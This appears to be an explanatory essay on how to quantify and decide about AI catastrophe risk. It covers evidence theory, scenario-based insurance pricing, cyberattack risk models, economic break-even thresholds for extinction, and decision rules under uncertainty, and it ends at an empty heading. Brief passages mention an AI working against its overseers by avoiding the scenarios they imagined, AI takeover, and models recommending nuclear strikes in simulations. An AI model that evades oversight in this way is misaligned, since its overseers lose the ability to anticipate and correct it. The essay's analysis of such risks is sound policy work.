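Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. Belief is similar under the two rules, at 0.03 and 0.042, but Plausibility is 0.32 under Yager's and 0.042 under Dempster's.

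Lohn also considers an analyst who trusts each expert only 30%. She multiplies their certainties by 0.3 and counts the rest as ignorance, so the triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The results for all the cases are:

| What the rest of each forecast means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
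| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with 30% trust in each expert | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with 30% trust in each expert | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, with 30% trust in each expert | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Combining the same two experts' estimates can thus give a Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32. Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same papers about AI, their evidence is not independent, and multiplying their certainties counts the papers twice. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for such cases. It works roughly like an average, so the result stays between the two experts' figures.

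Dempster's rule can combine two experts' estimates of 15% and 20% into 4.2%, which may seem odd because it is lower than both. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer if both experts started at 50% and then found separate evidence that lowered their estimates. But if they started at 1%, their evidence must have raised them, and combining it gives 81%. Anyone who combines forecasts this way needs to know where the forecasters started, and people disagree about the right starting point for AI.

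### Objections to evidence theory

Lohn concedes that the choice of rule for combining evidence can produce strange results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both allow, so Dempster's rule treats it as certain, though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% of the belief to ignorance, which is safer but gives little guidance on how to treat the patient.

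Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, made a more general criticism in 1990. Lohn quotes his view that Belief and Plausibility offered a rich language for describing evidence. But Pearl also argued that the available methods of combining evidence could not make that language a sound basis for decisions, and that simpler methods using ordinary likelihoods could compete with them. He interpreted Belief as the probability that the evidence proves a claim, but an official usually needs to know whether a disaster will happen, and nobody could have proved in advance that many past disasters would happen.

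Plausibility is also easy to misread. Almost any claim that nobody has investigated has a high Plausibility, and so does its opposite. The concerned group's triplet gives catastrophe a Plausibility of 0.9985 and "no catastrophe" a slightly higher 0.9995. This weakens Lohn's view that high Plausibility numbers might motivate more aggressive policy. Officials also can't always treat Belief and Plausibility as the lowest and highest reasonable probabilities because, as Lohn notes, combining the views of experts who disagree can make that interpretation wrong.

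Asking experts for a triplet does not make them better informed. Lohn calls both probability and Belief attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and he is unsure which would be more accurate. Experts have more practice with probabilities, but it may be easier to judge how reliable an expert is than whether her claim is true.

Most of these objections don't affect his practical proposal. He wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. In one study he cites, AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. An expert could accept that figure and still have little idea how a real crisis would develop or whether leaders would take a model's advice. A triplet of answers lets her express that uncertainty, even if nobody combines it with other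 experts' triplets.

### Inventing disasters and pricing them

Evidence theory can only be used to assess a stated claim, such as "AI will cause human extinction by 2100", so it does not help with disasters that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and colleagues try to imagine as many of these as possible before they happen, using a procedure they call dark speculation. They divide possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined.

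The procedure has a precedent in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday and scatters 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the northeast. With this much detail, an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in the area and add up the claims.

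Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar process for AI. An agency writes a detailed account of a disaster and sends it to underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk. The underwriters estimate how often such a disaster would occur and how much it would cost. The agency adds their estimates to the running total, publishes the result and starts on another scenario. The writers and underwriters work separately, so that an underwriter can give a frightening story a very low probability.

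The total is an expected loss, again the rate of events multiplied by their average cost. The analyst takes both figures from records for past disasters and from underwriters for imagined ones. Suppose ten years of records contain 20 AI-assisted attacks that cost $100 million each on average. That is an expected loss of $200 million a year. Underwriters then estimate that an imagined attack on the power grid has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year and would cost $60 billion. This adds $300 million a year, for a total of $500 million.

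An analyst who relied only on history would leave out the grid attack, because its observed rate is zero. But an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 200 has a 95% chance of not happening in any given decade, so its absence from the records is almost no evidence that it is impossible. Carpenter and colleagues give the error of the history-only analyst as

(π − 1) × λ × ξ,

where λ is the estimated rate of the imagined disaster, ξ is its estimated average cost and π is the share of the risk that she would notice anyway. If she notices none of it, her error is −$300 million a year. If she notices a quarter, it is −$225 million.

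This error is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the real chance of the grid attack were 1 in 20,000, its expected cost would be $3 million a year, and the analyst who ignored it would be much closer to the truth than the underwriters. Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes about the size of a loss, but their main calculation assumes that these mistakes average out to zero. They also discuss underwriters who exaggerate, and admit that one panicky underwriter could push the total past the point at which a regulator would ban a technology. The advantage over relying on history therefore depends on underwriters judging stories reasonably well.

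The estimate omits any disaster the writers have not imagined, however many rounds the agency completes. Each new scenario adds to the total, so the estimate may double in a year only because the writers have produced more scenarios. A run of unsurprising scenarios doesn't show that few surprises remain, since the writers may all have similar imaginations. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who speculate may become overconfident about what they have missed. They also raise a problem specific to AI, which is that a system working against its overseers might avoid the behaviour described in the scenarios and choose something the overseers have not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

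Underwriters also need a price for each loss. They can find one for the buildings and medical care in Atlanta, but not for human extinction.

### Measuring the steps of an attack

Engineers have long estimated the probability of disasters they have never seen by studying the parts that could fail. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first large-scale use of this approach for a complex machine. Its engineers worked backwards from a damaged reactor to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause the damage, and forwards from events such as a loss of coolant to their possible outcomes.

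The method is harder to apply to AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. It works when engineers can list the ways a machine might fail, but nobody can do that for a general-purpose AI system. Such a system's mistakes may also look like correct answers. The EU's Code of Practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no agreement on what that is.

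Cybercrime is the most promising place to start, because attacks are common and follow familiar steps. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. In each model, the expected yearly damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

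Because the four factors multiply, modest changes compound quickly. If AI raised each factor by half, the damage would be about five times as great. Errors compound too, so if an analyst's estimate of each factor were twice the true value, her estimate of the damage would be sixteen times too high.

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step. In the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, an attacker without AI help has a 60% chance of breaking in through a vulnerable system. If he gets in, he has a 50% chance of running his own code, and if he manages that, a 70% chance of gaining administrator privileges. His chance of completing all three steps is 21%, and more steps follow. But the estimates are rough. They range from 25% to 90% for breaking in, 20% to 90% for running code, and 25% to 90% for gaining privileges. Multiplying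 the three low figures gives about 1%, and multiplying the three high ones gives 73%.

The estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so Murray and colleagues use a computer to draw a value for each factor from its range and multiply the values. Repeating this many times gives a spread of possible losses. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which avoids mixing different people's answers, as that lowered the 2022 estimate of catastrophe.

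To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve cybersecurity test problems of a given difficulty. Collecting these estimates is slow. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part, and they covered only the risk model for ransomware attacks on smaller firms, which needed 50 estimates from each of them. For the other eight risk models, the researchers used a language model playing five different cybersecurity specialists, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

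In seven of the nine models, the best AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, since AI is good at writing personalized emails and researching victims. Expected damage fell for top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from the experts' ranges being narrower than those in the original data. With a hypothetical AI that could solve all the test problems, the estimated damage was much higher than with the AI of 2025.

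Human and simulated experts both assessed one ransomware model, and comparing their estimates gives some idea of the error. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of each other on average, but the simulated experts' figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans' final estimate of the increase in total damage could be more than ten times the simulated one. The human experts also disagreed among themselves, and a few very high answers pulled their average above the middle half of the results.

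Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models leave out improvements in defence and assume that criminals can get past an AI company's safeguards, both of which tend to raise the estimates. But the experts probably found it hard to allow for rare attacks with enormous damage, and the simulated experts may have been too conservative. A security team can more safely use comparisons within a model to see which step of an attack AI helps most, and therefore where to spend money.

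This method does not extend easily to the worst harms. It measures how much AI multiplies an existing danger, but for an attack that nobody currently attempts, the starting number of attackers is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The analyst therefore has to invent a figure. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new kinds of attack need a different approach. An irreversible loss of control over AI has the same problem because most of the steps leading to it have no records to start from.

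### Insurance as a practical test

Insurers lose their own money if they badly misjudge a risk, so their willingness to cover AI might show whether its harms can be calculated. In late 2025 several American insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But the German company Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and Carpenter and colleagues note that newer firms have entered the market.

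People in the industry gave two main reasons for caution, only the first of which is about calculation. They could not see inside the models well enough to judge how the models might fail, and they feared that a fault in one widely used model would produce thousands of claims at once.

Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a known 1% chance of a $1 million loss this year. The expected cost is $100 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will almost certainly pay between $70 million and $130 million. If every customer instead relies on the same AI model, and the model has a 1% chance of failing for all of them at once, the expected cost is still $100 million, but the insurer will pay either nothing or $10 billion. It may refuse to insure them because it does not have $10 billion, even though it knows the odds exactly.

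An insurer may be willing to sell cover even if no one knows the odds. If it limits each policy to $1 million and sells only a hundred, it can lose at most $100 million, and it can charge a high price to be safe. If losses turn out worse than expected, it can raise the price or leave the market when the policies expire.

American terrorism insurance shows how much the size of the possible loss matters. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost insurers more than $30 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which required insurers to offer the cover and promised government help with very large losses. Under the current terms, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, and neither insurers nor the government has to pay for losses beyond $100 billion in a year. The law made cover available by limiting what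 insurers could lose, even though terrorism was no easier to predict.

Nuclear power had a similar arrangement much earlier. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers provided $60 million of cover for each large reactor, the government promised up to $500 million more, and the law limited liability for an accident to the sum of the two. The Reactor Safety Study came eighteen years later, so private insurers had accepted part of the risk without a comparable estimate of its probability. Congress has repeatedly renewed the limit on liability since the study appeared. Insurers still did not cover everything once they had an estimate, because even a very unlikely accident could cost more than they could pay.

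State backing can make a harm insurable even when nobody can calculate the risk. Taxpayers then bear some of the largest losses, and victims may bear the rest if the damage exceeds the legal limit on liability. Government backing for AI insurance could help companies buy cover for ordinary failures, but the public could infer very little from the price of that cover about the chance of a catastrophe above the limit.

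For human extinction, insurance prices are as uninformative as betting odds, since nobody would be left to collect.

An insurer's refusal to cover AI losses is stronger evidence that it cannot estimate the risk if it also refuses small policies. A company that will cover $1 million of losses but not $1 billion is probably short of capital or worried about many claims arriving together. If it will not cover even $1 million at any price customers would plausibly pay, it may not know how to estimate the risk, or it may expect too few buyers to make the policy worth writing.

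## Weighing growth against extinction with assumed numbers

Some economists ask how likely an AI catastrophe would have to be to make developing the technology a bad bet. They can calculate this break-even probability from assumptions about how much AI would improve life, without estimating the actual risk. If it came out as high as 50%, or as low as one in a million, people with very different estimates of the risk might still agree on what to do.

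### The break-even rule

Economists measure how good a future is in units of utility, and in these calculations they set the utility of extinction at zero. Let U(without) be the total utility people can expect if nobody develops the AI, and U(with) the total if somebody does and it goes well. If p is the probability that developing it kills everyone, going ahead is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × U(with) ≥ U(without).

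The break-even probability, p*, makes the two sides equal:

p* = 1 − U(without) / U(with).

Suppose AI would raise lifetime utility by 50%, from 100 to 150. Then p* is 1 − 100/150, or about 33%. At that risk, a two-thirds chance of 150 has an expected value of 100. If AI would raise utility by only 2%, from 100 to 102, p* is about 2%.

The answer also depends on how good life already is compared with extinction. If life without AI is worth 1,000 instead of 100, the same gain of 50 units justifies a risk of only 4.8%, because people have more to lose.

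### What faster growth is worth

In most of these models, AI's benefit is that people can consume more, so the analyst has to decide how much utility extra consumption brings. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, so utility has no upper limit. If utility curves more sharply, each doubling adds less than the one before and utility never passes a fixed ceiling, so economists call it bounded. They describe the curvature with a number for risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for sharper curves.

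In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used this approach to ask how much extinction risk faster growth could justify. He started from the value Americans place on their lives, about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. That is $250,000 a year, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption. If a year of life today has a utility of 6 and risk aversion is 2, doubling consumption raises the utility of a year to 6.5, and infinite consumption raises it only to 7.

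In one of his models, people decide once whether to develop an AI that would either kill everyone immediately or raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. Jones also considered an AI that halves the death rate, and one that delivers infinite consumption at once. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
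| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

With risk aversion of 2, total utility in his formula is 325 without AI and 341.7 with 10% growth, so p* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises p* only to 7.1%, because utility is already close to its ceiling. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also bring people close to the ceiling eventually, so AI mainly gets them there sooner. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use utility functions that curve more sharply.

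Longer lives change the answer because extra years don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) observes that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television, but people with high living standards need more years to enjoy them. In his model, halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This raises total utility with AI from 341.7 to 458, and p* to 29%.

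In another of his models, the danger lasts as long as people use the AI. Consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a 1% hazard rate, which is the chance of extinction in a given year if it has not happened yet. A year of life is initially worth six years' consumption, so a 1% risk is as bad for people as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than the 10% they gain. Life becomes more valuable as they get richer, and they should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. With risk aversion of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and they have run a 4% risk. If the hazard rate is 2%, the risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, so they should never switch the AI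 on.

Jones made up the 1% and 2% hazard rates to show how the model works. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people think extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower thresholds.

### Why another model gives 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a much more cautious result. They compare a world where humans keep making the important decisions with one where AI takes over. They expect consumption to grow by 1.75% a year in the first world and perhaps 20–30% in the second, because slow human decisions would hold back the first economy. An imaginary planner who wants what is best for humanity chooses between these worlds. She discounts the future at 3% a year, so she gives utility about 3% less weight for each year she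 has to wait for it.

With risk aversion of 1.5 and 30% growth after the takeover, she should choose AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With logarithmic utility the threshold is 45%, and with risk aversion of 2 it is about 0.001%.

Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that makes everyone rich but is certain to kill them later. Under the assumptions behind the 0.28% result, the planner would accept this if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. The two results are the same because, at a 3% discount rate, everything from year 196 onwards carries 0.28% of the weight of the whole future. I doubt many people would consider certain extinction in 196 years no worse than a 0.28% chance of it today.

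If the yearly risk keeps rising as consumption grows, extinction is certain in the long run. The planner should then never choose AI, unless the link between consumption and risk is too weak to show up in the calculations. If the yearly risk rises but eventually levels off, she could accept a risk of up to about 1 in 11,000 a year.

The 0.28% threshold depends heavily on how good Growiec and Prettner assume life is today. They assign zero utility to consuming only the minimum needed to survive. Their published thresholds are consistent with present consumption of 47,000 times that minimum. This figure appears to be yearly consumption in dollars, with the minimum set at one dollar. With risk aversion of 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility, so even unlimited wealth could hardly improve their lives.

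These assumptions also make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. If the planner uses Jones's figure but keeps the same risk aversion, discount rate and growth rates, total utility is about 215 without AI and 256 with it, and the threshold rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner rightly stress that their results are very sensitive to risk aversion, but the starting value of life matters just as much here. Jones's value is at least based on the figures American agencies use to decide how much to spend on safety.

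Lowering the discount rate can raise or lower the threshold, depending on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, a fast-growing economy stays ahead of a slow one forever, so a planner who cares more about the distant future will accept a larger immediate risk. In Growiec and Prettner's example with 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1% raises the threshold from 45% to 69%. With risk aversion of 1.5, utility in both economies eventually approaches the same ceiling, and the same change lowers the threshold from 0.28% to 0.22%.

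Jones found that the acceptable extinction risk is much higher when AI also lengthens lives. With infinite consumption, risk aversion of 2 and almost no discounting, halving the death rate raises it from 3% to 91%. Part of the increase comes from faster population growth, since he kept the birth rate fixed while fewer people died. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the length of life justifies a 50% risk.

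### How much to pay for a lower risk

A government that expects companies to build the AI anyway might ask how much it should spend on making it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of those it threatened. Jones does not claim this was the right amount. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person.

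Spending that much makes sense only if the money removes the risk. Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and each full year's GDP spent halves what is left of the removable half. He finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 1.58 years' GDP in total. This cuts the removable risk from 0.5% to about 0.17% and leaves a total risk of 0.67%.

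This calculation counts only people already alive. If the government also gives weight to an equal number of future people, the best level of spending rises to 29.5% of GDP. If the starting risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best level of spending falls to zero.

Nobody knows how much safety a year's GDP would buy. Jones therefore ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen values, including starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the runs it was zero because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little to reduce it. The average depends on the ranges he chose for the unknown numbers. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said he could not give the exact right number.

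Growiec and Prettner calculate even larger figures for the share of consumption their planner would give up each year, forever, to remove the risk completely. With logarithmic utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, she would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, she would give up about 25%. The figure stays above 10% for every growth and discount rate they tried. With risk aversion above 1, she would either refuse to build the AI or give up almost everything she had.

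Part of the reason is that the economy in this example grows eightfold in about seven years. Giving up seven-eighths of consumption therefore sets people back only about seven years, although the first few years would be miserable. No government today could raise money on this scale by promising 30% growth. Even a much smaller payment would be a large increase over past spending. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020.

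### The deaths that delay fails to prevent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has long argued that preventing extinction should be a priority, but in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) he makes a case for accepting a high risk of it. He compares developing AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from ageing and disease. If such an AI could cure these conditions, some of the people who die during a delay would otherwise have lived.

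He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. With successful AI, everybody would have the same yearly chance of death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%, and would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching the AI therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any p below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%.

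This calculation leaves out discounting and risk aversion, which Bostrom adds later. Because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future, a 3% discount rate lowers the threshold for launching now rather than never from 97% to about 44%. He also acknowledges that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, even though the flip would not change their life expectancy.

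A bigger assumption is that only people who already exist count, which Bostrom calls the person-affecting perspective. His calculation gives no weight to the future generations who would never exist if everyone died. Suppose it gave equal weight to 1,000 such generations, each as large as today's population and living for 80 years, and that they would do equally well with or without an early launch. The threshold would then fall from 97% to 1.7%. It would fall less if an early launch also gave those generations much longer lives.

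Bostrom does not claim that only existing people matter. In a note at the start of an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he set aside the question of what would best reduce existential risk. Replying to a critic, he said the person-affecting view might be part of a more plausible position but was not the one he would endorse overall. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as mostly an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

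The comparison between launching now and never also leaves out the option of launching later. If researchers can make the AI safer, waiting lowers the risk of extinction, but more people die before the launch. In Bostrom's timing models, one in 40 existing people dies each year. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% and a year's work lowers it to 18%. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of one-fortieth, which just offsets the deaths during that year. If the risk started at 50% and fell by a tenth each year, it would be worth waiting about nine years.

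In his paper, the best delay is usually shorter than ten years, except where the risk is very high and safety improves slowly. There is little reason for a long delay if safety improves very quickly, because a short one is enough, or if it hardly improves at all, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. Discounting lengthens the best delay when AI only extends life, but can shorten it when AI also makes life much better, because an impatient person wants the better life soon.

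Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after the AI becomes available, since researchers could then test the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop it quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. A long pause before the AI exists is less attractive in this model because researchers would learn less each year.

The model's constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5% of the world's population dies each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day the real figure is about 0.8%. A constant 2.5% fits the average person's remaining life of about 40 years, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. About a third as many of them would therefore die during a one-year delay as the model assumes, and a planner who used the real death rate would wait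 longer.

Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extends Jones's model and also allows for pauses during which safety could improve. The post was corrected in August 2025 because an error had kept the code from finding the best overall answer for each case. With the corrected code, pausing was the best choice under some settings.

### Comparing the thresholds with published estimates

A government could try to decide by comparing one of these thresholds with one of the published estimates of the risk. The answer would depend on which threshold it chose:

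| Threshold | Main assumptions | Published medians below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28% (Growiec and Prettner) | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 | Skeptics (0.1%) |
| 4.9% (Jones) | 10% growth, risk aversion of 2 | Skeptics, superforecasters (0.38%), AI experts in the 2022 tournament (3%) |
| 29% (Jones) | The same, with half the death rate | All of those, plus published AI researchers (10%) and the concerned group (25%) |
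| 97% (Bostrom) | 1,400 more years of life, no discounting, only existing people count | All of them |

The government could go ahead even on the concerned group's estimate if it believes that AI will halve the death rate, but it should stop even on the superforecasters' estimate if it uses Growiec and Prettner's main assumptions.

The comparison is rough because the thresholds apply to the chance that everyone dies if a particular AI is developed, whereas most of the estimates allow for the possibility that nobody builds such an AI. Some estimates also count outcomes that people could survive.

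Using the risk of extinction given a takeover, instead of the overall risk, can reverse the answer. In Growiec and Prettner's made-up breakdown of the superforecasters' 0.38%, extremely capable AI has a 20% chance of arriving, then a 10% chance of taking over, and a takeover has a 19% chance of ending in extinction or something similar. A superforecaster who held these views should compare 19%, not 0.38%, with the thresholds for choosing a takeover, and would also reject the gamble under Jones's 4.9% threshold.

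### Which disagreements matter

These models show that two people can agree on the risk of extinction and reasonably disagree about developing AI. They also help show where more information could change a decision. For someone who thinks the risk is 10%, whether AI would cure the diseases of old age may matter more than whether it would make the economy grow by 10% or 30% a year. A medical breakthrough that did not require such dangerous AI would weaken the case for taking the risk, because people would already have some of the extra years of life that AI might provide.

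The models cannot show what utility looks like for people far richer than anyone alive. Economists estimate risk aversion from ordinary decisions, and most of the estimates Growiec and Prettner cite are above 1. But those decisions involve modest changes in income, not a 55-fold rise in consumption or the end of humanity. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's willingness to let her consumption vary over time may be a poor guide to how much existential risk humanity should accept.

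A model with a single planner also leaves out disagreements between people. Jones points out that someone very poor has more to gain from growth and might accept a risk that a rich person would refuse. Bostrom makes a similar point about old or ill people, who may not survive a delay. In practice a few politicians and company leaders may make the decision, and Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to gamble. Whether unborn people should count is an ethical question that estimates of risk aversion can't answer.

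The break-even rule also does not provide the probability of extinction. Many of the thresholds lie between 1% and 50%, as does much of the disagreement about the risk. So a government that knows only that the risk is between 0.1% and 25% cannot tell whether it is above or below a threshold of 4.9%.

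## Decision rules for when probabilities are unknown

A government that can only narrow the risk of an AI catastrophe to between 0.1% and 25% still has to choose a policy. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for choosing without a single agreed probability. A made-up example shows how they work. The government can let AI develop at full speed or slow it down, and the AI may turn out to be benign or dangerous:

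| | AI is benign | AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −1,000 |
| Slowing | 70 | −200 |

Higher numbers are better. Slowing development lowers the value of the outcome by 30 units if the AI is benign, because the benefits arrive later, and raises it by 800 units if the AI is dangerous, because researchers have more time to find and correct its faults.

If the government knew the probability of danger, p, it could compare expected values. Full speed is worth 100 − 1,100p and slowing is worth 70 − 270p, so slowing is better if p is above 30/830, or about 3.6%. The range from 0.1% to 25% spans this threshold.

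### Equal probabilities

Under the Principle of Insufficient Reason, someone who has no reason to think one outcome more likely than another treats them as equally likely. With a 50% chance of danger, full speed has an expected value of −450 and slowing down has an expected value of −65, so the government should slow down.

The main argument for assigning equal probabilities is that any other split would favour one outcome without evidence. The rule also applies very widely. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Greg Bognar argued that calculating expected value with equal probabilities gives the same answers as a well-known version of the precautionary principle wherever that version applies, and also gives answers in cases that version does not cover.

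Sunstein calls the rule essentially arbitrary, because having no reason to think the probabilities differ is not a reason to think they are equal. The result also depends on how the analyst describes the outcomes. If she divides benign AI into "AI that cures ageing" and "AI that only makes people richer", the chance of danger falls from a half to a third, even though she has no new evidence. If she lists 27 kinds of benign AI, all with the same values as in the table, it falls to 1 in 28, which is just below 3.6%, so the rule now favours full speed.

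The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for the similar mistake of treating real-life uncertainties like the known odds in a casino. A 50% estimate based on ignorance looks the same as one based on a thousand coin tosses, so officials may trust them equally.

### Maximin

A government could instead ignore probabilities and use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −1,000 at full speed and −200 with slowing, so under this rule it would slow down. The government only has to rank the outcomes and doesn't need to know how much worse one is than another.

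The political philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made most sense when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and cannot accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whom Sunstein quotes, gives the example of a choice between two gambles. One ends with either $100 or a bullet, and the other with either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to choose the second, because the extra $50 is not worth risking death.

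The usual objection to maximin is that it considers only the worst outcomes. Even if benign AI at full speed were worth a million units instead of 100, the government would still have to slow down. Economists also complained that only a person with infinite aversion to risk would follow Rawls's advice. Sunstein replies that this criticism assumes the chooser has probabilities, which she lacks under pure Knightian uncertainty. He accepts that it has some force when officials know a range of probabilities. If they know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin can still require them to eliminate that risk at great cost.

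Sunstein also imagines a society facing many potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and just as many hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, with probabilities of up to 90%. If it follows maximin, it may spend so much on the first potential catastrophe that it has nothing left to prevent a very bad event that will almost certainly happen.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret gives some weight to the benefits that caution sacrifices. The regret of a choice is the difference between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances, and the rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Slowing has a regret of 30 if the AI is benign, and full speed has a regret of 800 if it is dangerous, so the government should choose slowing. But if benign AI at full speed were worth 1,000, the regret of slowing would rise to 930, and the government should choose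 full speed. To apply the rule, the government therefore needs to know how large the gains and losses are, as well as their order.

The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret to maximin, partly because it can support precautions that may not work. Hansson's example of a dying lake, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the difference. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and in every case it would harm animals that drink the water. Suppose the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment, if the lake dies anyway, and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. The largest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson defends the maximin answer because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case.

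Slowing AI might also fail to make it safer. Suppose the government adds a case in which disaster happens either way, with a value of −1,000 at full speed and −1,030 with slowing. Maximin now favours full speed because its worst outcome is 30 units better, even though slowing could save 800 in another case. Minimax regret still favours slowing, because its largest regret remains 30. This is a serious weakness of maximin, since nobody can guarantee that slowing will work.

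Minimax regret has a different weakness. In the original table, add a crash programme that is worth 1,000 if the AI is benign and −5,000 if it is dangerous. The programme's largest regret is 4,800, so the government will not choose it. But adding it raises the largest regret of slowing to 930 and that of full speed to only 900. Under the rule, full speed now ranks above slowing only because the crash programme is available.

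### The worst expected value over a range of probabilities

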